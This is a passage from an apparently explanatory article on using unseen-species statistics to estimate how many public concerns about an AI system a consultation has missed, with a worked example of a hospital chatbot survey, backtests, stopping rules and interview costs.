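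### Estimates for language models' answers

None of the five projects in the table reports an estimate of how many concerns it missed, and no such estimate seems to exist for any other collection of concerns about AI. Researchers have applied unseen-species statistics to language models, as Spangher and colleagues did, for example, with instructions that models wrote.

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many theorems and diseases a model could name. Using their method, KnowSum, they asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems. They kept only the names they could find in Wikipedia or two mathematical databases, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem came up. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but the estimated totals were 1,064 and 1,189, which reverses their order. The database check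 removed invented theorems, which would otherwise have been false singletons, but nobody has a comparable reference work for human concerns.

Li and colleagues tested KnowSum by hiding some of the answers and forecasting how many new theorems the hidden answers contained. The forecasts were accurate for hidden samples up to three times as large as the visible one. But the published totals are forecasts for a sample 100 times as large as the one the researchers had collected. By the worst-case standard described earlier, even 600,000 answers are enough to forecast only for a sample about five times as large.

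They chose 100 partly because the estimates levelled off at around 80. However, the formula would level off for any model. It uses only the first few counts, often eight, and with eight it multiplies the number of singletons by:

t × (1 − (t/(t + 1))⁸)

This multiplier is 7.57 when t is 80 and 7.65 when t is 100, and it never exceeds 8. The multipliers for the other counts also level off, and the formula turns into an eighth-order jackknife, so its estimate would flatten even if a model could keep naming new theorems forever.

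The number of theorems found and the estimated total both generally rose when the researchers gave clearer instructions, asked for more theorems at a time, or raised the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. Each estimated total therefore applies to one model with one prompt and one group of settings.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) uses much smaller samples, about ten answers from a model to the same question. It groups the answers by meaning and estimates how many meanings the model could produce. One of its formulas divides the number of meanings found by the Good-Turing coverage, which gives the right total only if all meanings are equally likely.

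In the worked example from Vipulanandan and colleagues, a model gave six meanings in 15 answers, and 21 other meanings with a 1% chance each remained unseen. Good-Turing came close to the true missing mass, but the coverage formula gives only 1.5 unseen meanings and Chao1 gives about two. Both counts are far too low because the singletons, with chances of 13% to 15% each, were much more common than the unseen meanings.

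McCabe and colleagues mainly wanted to detect wrong answers. A model that gives many different answers to a factual question is probably uncertain, so even an inaccurate count can help detect errors. Their estimates were among the best of the methods they compared, but that doesn't show that the estimated number of meanings was correct, and they had no true number to compare it with.

### Why simulated respondents can't replace people

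A language model can answer as a nurse, a farmer or a pensioner, so simulating a consultation might cost less than holding one. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. So many used language models as stand-ins for people that the reviewers added a question about whether any actual people had been consulted for each paper. They warn that relying on synthetic data and on models as judges could leave people fewer ways to contest the values in AI systems.

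Simulated answers are a problem for estimating missing concerns because they come from a different population than people's answers. Suppose people have 100 concerns, and a model playing various respondents can produce 60 of them, along with 15 that nobody holds. After enough simulated answers, all 75 will have come up many times, leaving no singletons, so Good-Turing will estimate the missing mass as zero and Chao1 will estimate the total as 75. Both estimates are right about the model, but they leave out 40 concerns that people hold, and a longer simulation would never reveal them.

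Raising the model's temperature would probably increase the variety of simulated concerns, as it generally did with theorems, but it would not change the number of concerns that people have. The result also depends on who writes the descriptions of the imaginary respondents. If nobody thinks to include a person with a rare disease, the model is unlikely to mention that person's concerns.

A model's list can still be a useful starting point if people test it. A project could ask 100 people an open question before showing them anything, then check how many of their concerns the model had listed. If they mentioned concerns 200 times and 12 of those mentions were of concerns not on the list, the list would be missing about 6% of what such people mention, give or take about two percentage points. The project could then show people the model's other suggestions, ask whether they share them, and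 count those answers separately.

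## Checking an estimate, deciding when to stop and reporting it

Suppose a hospital plans to offer its patients a chatbot that explains appointments and test results. It interviews a random sample of 400 patients about what they want from the chatbot and what worries them, 360 in the national language and 40 through an interpreter. These proportions match those among all its patients. Two coders apply a written rule to the transcripts and find 176 concerns.

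| Patients who raised the concern | Number of concerns |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 or more | 105 |

Based on the singletons, the hospital can expect about one new concern for every 13 further patients (31/400). Chao2 estimates that about 25 concerns are missing and that the total is 201, with a 95% interval from 186 to 237. If the hospital interviews 200 more patients in the same proportions, the Good-Toulmin formula forecasts 12 new concerns, give or take nine. The list looks nearly complete, but the hospital should run five checks before relying on these numbers.

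### Hide a third of the interviews

The hospital can backtest its method by using only the first 267 interviews to forecast how many new concerns the other 133 will add. This extends the sample by half, as does the forecast for 200 more patients. The first 267 interviews produced 162 concerns, with 33 singletons and 17 doubletons, which gives a forecast of 13 new concerns and a 95% range from 4 to 22. The other 133 interviews added 14, which is within that range, so the forecast passes.

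If they had added 30, patients' concerns or the interviewers' questions would probably have changed along the way. If they had added two, the interviewers might have been steering patients away from concerns already on the list. Comparing the forecast with the result can miss coding errors, because false singletons that arrive at a steady rate inflate both by the same amount.

Böhme made eleven forecasts of this kind while testing a program that handles images, predicting what share of its code the tests would reach by a later time. Eight were within one percentage point. The worst, made after ten minutes, was 71.7% for the fifteenth minute, but the tests reached 83.3% because the testing tool had adapted its inputs to what it found. A backtest on the first ten minutes could not have predicted that jump. An interviewer who finds a productive new question could cause a similar one.

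### Repeat the estimate as the sample grows

Next, the hospital recalculates Chao2 for random subsets of its interviews. The estimated total averages 191 concerns with 200 patients and 196 with 300, compared with 201 for all 400. The estimate rises only 5% as the sample doubles, which is small compared with the margin of error, so the hospital treats it as stable. The steady rise still hints that some of the missing concerns are rarer than the singletons.

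Böhme's published figures show that a stable-looking total can be misleading. After 12 hours, the tests had found 4,944 different paths through the program, and Chao1 put the total at about 6,370. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 5,200, which implied that the tests had found 98% of all paths, and Böhme suggested that a tester should probably stop there. After a week, the tests had found 5,392 paths, more than the total estimated at 24 hours.

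### Compare estimators and levels of detail

The first-order jackknife estimates that 31 concerns are missing and the second-order version estimates 43. Across all three methods, the estimated totals run from 201 to 219. This narrow range is only mildly reassuring, since all three methods use the same singletons. A wide range would have shown that the estimate depended heavily on each method's assumptions about rare concerns.

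The hospital also tries the formula that microbiologists use to spot false singletons. Applied to the numbers of concerns that two, three and four patients raised, the formula gives an estimate of about 22 singletons, but the hospital counted 31. The coders recheck all 31 and find no duplicates, so the surplus is probably real.

Then the coders merge the 176 concerns into 52 broader ones. Only three of these come from just one patient each and five from exactly two, so Chao2 estimates that about one is missing. This list would be complete enough for a summary of broad themes, but the hospital also wants to test the chatbot on each specific concern.

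### Estimate each group separately

Of the 31 singletons, 12 came from the 360 patients interviewed in the national language and 19 from the 40 who had an interpreter. The leave-one-out argument also works within each group. Removing one patient loses an average of 12/360, or 0.033, concerns from the whole list in the first group and 19/40, or 0.475, in the second. The hospital should therefore expect one new concern from every 30 further patients interviewed in the national language and about one from every two who have an interpreter.

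The pooled rate of 0.078 is correct for an average patient, because it weights the two groups' rates by their size (90% at 0.033 and 10% at 0.475). But it hides the high rate in the smaller group, because nine patients in ten belong to the group whose list is nearly complete.

The estimate of missing concerns also changes. Among the concerns that none of the 360 patients raised, 19 came up in exactly one interpreted interview and four in exactly two. Applying Chao2 to these counts gives 39/40 × 19²/(2 × 4), or 44 missing concerns, compared with 25 from the pooled counts. Both figures are lower bounds on the number of concerns that nobody in either group raised. The 44 is unreliable because it depends on only four concerns that came up exactly twice, but even the bias-corrected formula gives 33.

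This check works only for groups that the hospital interviewed and recorded. If the hospital had interviewed nobody through an interpreter, all five checks could still have come out well, because none of them can detect a concern that had no chance of coming up.

### Is another interview worth its cost?

A simple rule is to keep interviewing while the expected number of new concerns from the next interview, multiplied by the value of each, exceeds the cost of that interview. Mathematicians have studied this kind of decision for decades. *Optimal strategies for discovering new species in continuous time* (2016), for example, studies which rule maximises the expected payoff when each new species earns a reward and searching has a fixed cost per unit of time.

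When deciding whether to stop interviewing, it is usually enough to consider only the next interview. In an unchanging population, the true rate of new concerns can only fall as the list grows, so if the next interview isn't worth its cost, later ones won't be either.

Suppose the hospital would pay $2,000 to hear about a concern before the chatbot launches rather than after. An interview costs $200, or $300 with an interpreter.

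| | All patients | National language | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New concerns per further patient | 0.078 | 0.033 | 0.475 |
| Value of those concerns | $155 | $67 | $950 |
| Cost of the interview | $210 | $200 | $300 |
| Cost per new concern | $2,710 | $6,000 | $630 |

The hospital should stop interviewing altogether if it uses the pooled rate, but if it uses each group's own rate, it should stop only the interviews in the national language and continue those with the interpreter. If nobody can agree on what a concern is worth, a manager can still use the last row to decide whether $630 or $6,000 is too much to pay for one.

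Another 200 interviews in the original proportions would cost $42,000 and reveal about 12 new concerns. Another 40 interviews with the interpreter would cost $12,000 and reveal about 16 (range 4 to 28). The hospital therefore drops the larger plan and books the interpreter.

Real interviews can cost much more than these. Griffin and Hauser put the full cost at $1,000 to $2,000 each in 1991, much of it for staff time. One firm estimated that thirty interviews took over 250 hours to observe, read and summarise. A thirty-first interview about coolers and picnic baskets would have revealed about 1.3 new needs, at a cost of roughly $800 to $1,600 per need. Griffin and Hauser calculate that a firm with many products and market segments could save between $250,000 and $2 million by interviewing 20 customers per segment instead of 30.

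#### When to check the rate

Ayed and colleagues suggest collecting data until the estimated number of new items per person first falls below a chosen threshold. For the interpreted interviews, the threshold would be $300/$2,000, or 0.15. When there are few singletons, the estimate fluctuates, so a project that checks it after every interview may stop because the estimate fell below the threshold by chance. Checking after every twenty interviews would reduce this risk.

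The time since the last new concern is an even worse guide. In Böhme's tests, 18 minutes had passed since the last new path at the 12-hour mark, although the expected wait was about a minute and a half. At 24 hours, only 31 seconds had passed, although the singletons implied an average wait of 15 minutes.

*Bayesian discovery of species in multiple areas* (2025) argues for looking further ahead than the next observation. In its example, the chance that the next observation would be a new species was already close to zero after 158 observations, but the chance of finding at least one new species rose towards certainty as the planned sample grew. The hospital would almost certainly hear a new concern from 200 more patients, but to set a budget it needs to know how many new concerns to expect.

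### Stopping when no common concern can be missing

Some projects can accept many missing concerns as long as none is common. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on how common the most common missing item could be. Such a project can choose a threshold, such as 5% of people, and stop when the limit falls below it.

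If 7.2% of patients would raise a particular concern, named in advance, forty interviews would miss it about 5% of the time. A limit that covers every missing concern at once must be higher than 7.2%, because any one of many concerns could have been missed. Colombi and colleagues use the average number of concerns per person to cap the number of common concerns. If patients raise eight concerns each on average, at most 80 concerns can each be raised by 10% of patients or more.

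With eight concerns per patient, their formula gives a 95% limit of 2.2% for the hospital's 400 interviews and 17% for the 40 interpreted interviews alone. The hospital therefore can't rule out that it has missed a concern that one in six patients who use an interpreter would raise.

Colombi and colleagues compared their rule with the common practice of stopping at 99% estimated coverage. In simulations where the goal was to find every species present in at least 0.5% of samples, the coverage rule often stopped too early when there were few very rare species, and kept sampling long after the relevant species had been found when there were many. The coverage rule also never stops if 1% or more of the records are false singletons. Their rule missed almost none of the relevant species, even with false singletons. Their limit applies to a sample size fixed in advance, so checking it repeatedly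 adds chances for error, but the simulations suggest that this matters little.

The two kinds of stopping rule can conflict. In data on tumour mutations, Colombi and colleagues found that the list of mutations was still growing at an almost constant rate, yet each unseen mutation probably occurred in fewer than 5% of patients. In a similar situation, researchers who want to find every concern would continue, while those who want only the common ones could stop.

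*Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features* (2026) proposes a Bayesian version, which stops when all the missing items are probably rarer than the threshold. This is meant to use the data better, but the answer depends on the model.

### Grave concerns and trivial ones

So far, a complaint that the chatbot's greeting is too long counts as much as a fear that it will mistranslate a dose. If people mentioned important concerns more often than trivial ones, the missing concerns would tend to be minor.

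Griffin and Hauser used the needs from the cooler interviews to test whether customers mention important needs more often. They asked 133 students to rate each need's importance on a nine-point scale, then redrew the accumulation curve using only the most important needs. The curve was not significantly different from the one for all needs, so customers were no more likely to mention an important need than any other. If the same holds for the needs that nobody voiced, thirty interviews missed about a tenth of the important ones too. The study covered one product and only students rated the needs, so the result may not carry over to concerns about AI. But it is a good reason to check before using frequency as a measure of importance.

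Kornish and Ulrich sometimes found higher ratings for ideas that resembled many others, which suggests the opposite, but the effect was tiny. The strongest of the ten correlations was 0.064.

A further reason for caution is that few customers voice "exciting" needs. A project can find out how important these are by asking people to rate the needs on the finished list. At one consumer-goods company, such ratings closely matched customers' interest in seven product ideas, each designed around a different need (the rank correlations were about 0.9).

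#### Weighting by severity

The estimate itself can also account for severity. Suppose the hospital's nurses score each concern without knowing how many patients raised it. Among the singletons, they give three grave concerns 10 points each and the other 28 concerns 1 point each, for a total of 58. The next patient should then add an average of 58/400 = 0.145 points of new severity. The leave-one-out argument still holds, because leaving out a patient removes the points for any concerns that only that patient raised. Replacing the numbers of singletons and doubletons in Chao2 with their total points gives a lower bound on the severity still missing.

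Weighting makes the estimate noisier. Three concerns supply more than half the total, and chance variation in the singletons alone gives an error of about 31%, compared with 18% for the plain count. The problem gets worse with extreme weights. A concern worth 10,000 points that one patient in 100,000 would raise adds 0.1 points per patient, nearly as much as all the other missing concerns together. But a sample of 400 patients has only about a 1 in 250 chance of including that concern, and without it the data contain no evidence that it exists.

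Reporting the grave concerns separately may be clearer. Three grave singletons among 400 patients imply about one new grave concern per 133 further patients. If two of the three came from interpreted interviews, the rate for that group would be one per twenty, which is a stronger reason to keep interviewing that group. These estimates are rough because the counts are so small.

### What the hospital should publish

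The forty extra interviews add 15 new concerns, close to the forecast of 16, and bring the list to 191. Of these 191 concerns, 26 were each raised in only one interview, which was one of the 80 interpreted ones. The next interpreted interview should therefore add 26/80, or about 0.33, new concerns. That expected gain is worth $650 and the interview costs $300, so the hospital should continue, but it has spent its budget and has to publish.

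The two groups can no longer be pooled without adjusting for their sizes, because patients with an interpreter are now 18% of the sample but still 10% of all patients. Dividing the 35 singletons by the 440 patients sampled gives 0.080 new concerns per patient, whereas weighting each group's rate by its share of all patients gives 0.055.

For the lower bound, the hospital uses the interpreted interviews, where 26 concerns came from one patient and ten from two, after excluding everything the other group raised. Its statement could read:

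> In March and April, the hospital interviewed 360 patients in the national language and 80 through an interpreter, chosen at random within each group from everyone who had attended in the past year. Two coders treated answers as the same concern if one specific, testable change to the chatbot would satisfy both patients. The resulting list has 191 concerns, of which 35 came from one patient each and 24 from exactly two. It includes an estimated 99.7% of what patients interviewed in the national language mention, but only 96% of what patients with an interpreter mention, and about one in three further patients with an interpreter would add a new concern. At least 33 concerns are probably missing, so the total is probably at least 224. Allowing for chance, the lower limit for the total is 204, but there could be many more than 224. The list may still lack a concern that up to 9% of patients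 with an interpreter would raise. Forty more interviews with an interpreter would probably add between 3 and 19 concerns. These figures do not cover patients who declined or were too ill to take part, concerns that patients would not tell the hospital, or concerns that arise once people use the chatbot. They also count every concern equally, however serious it is.
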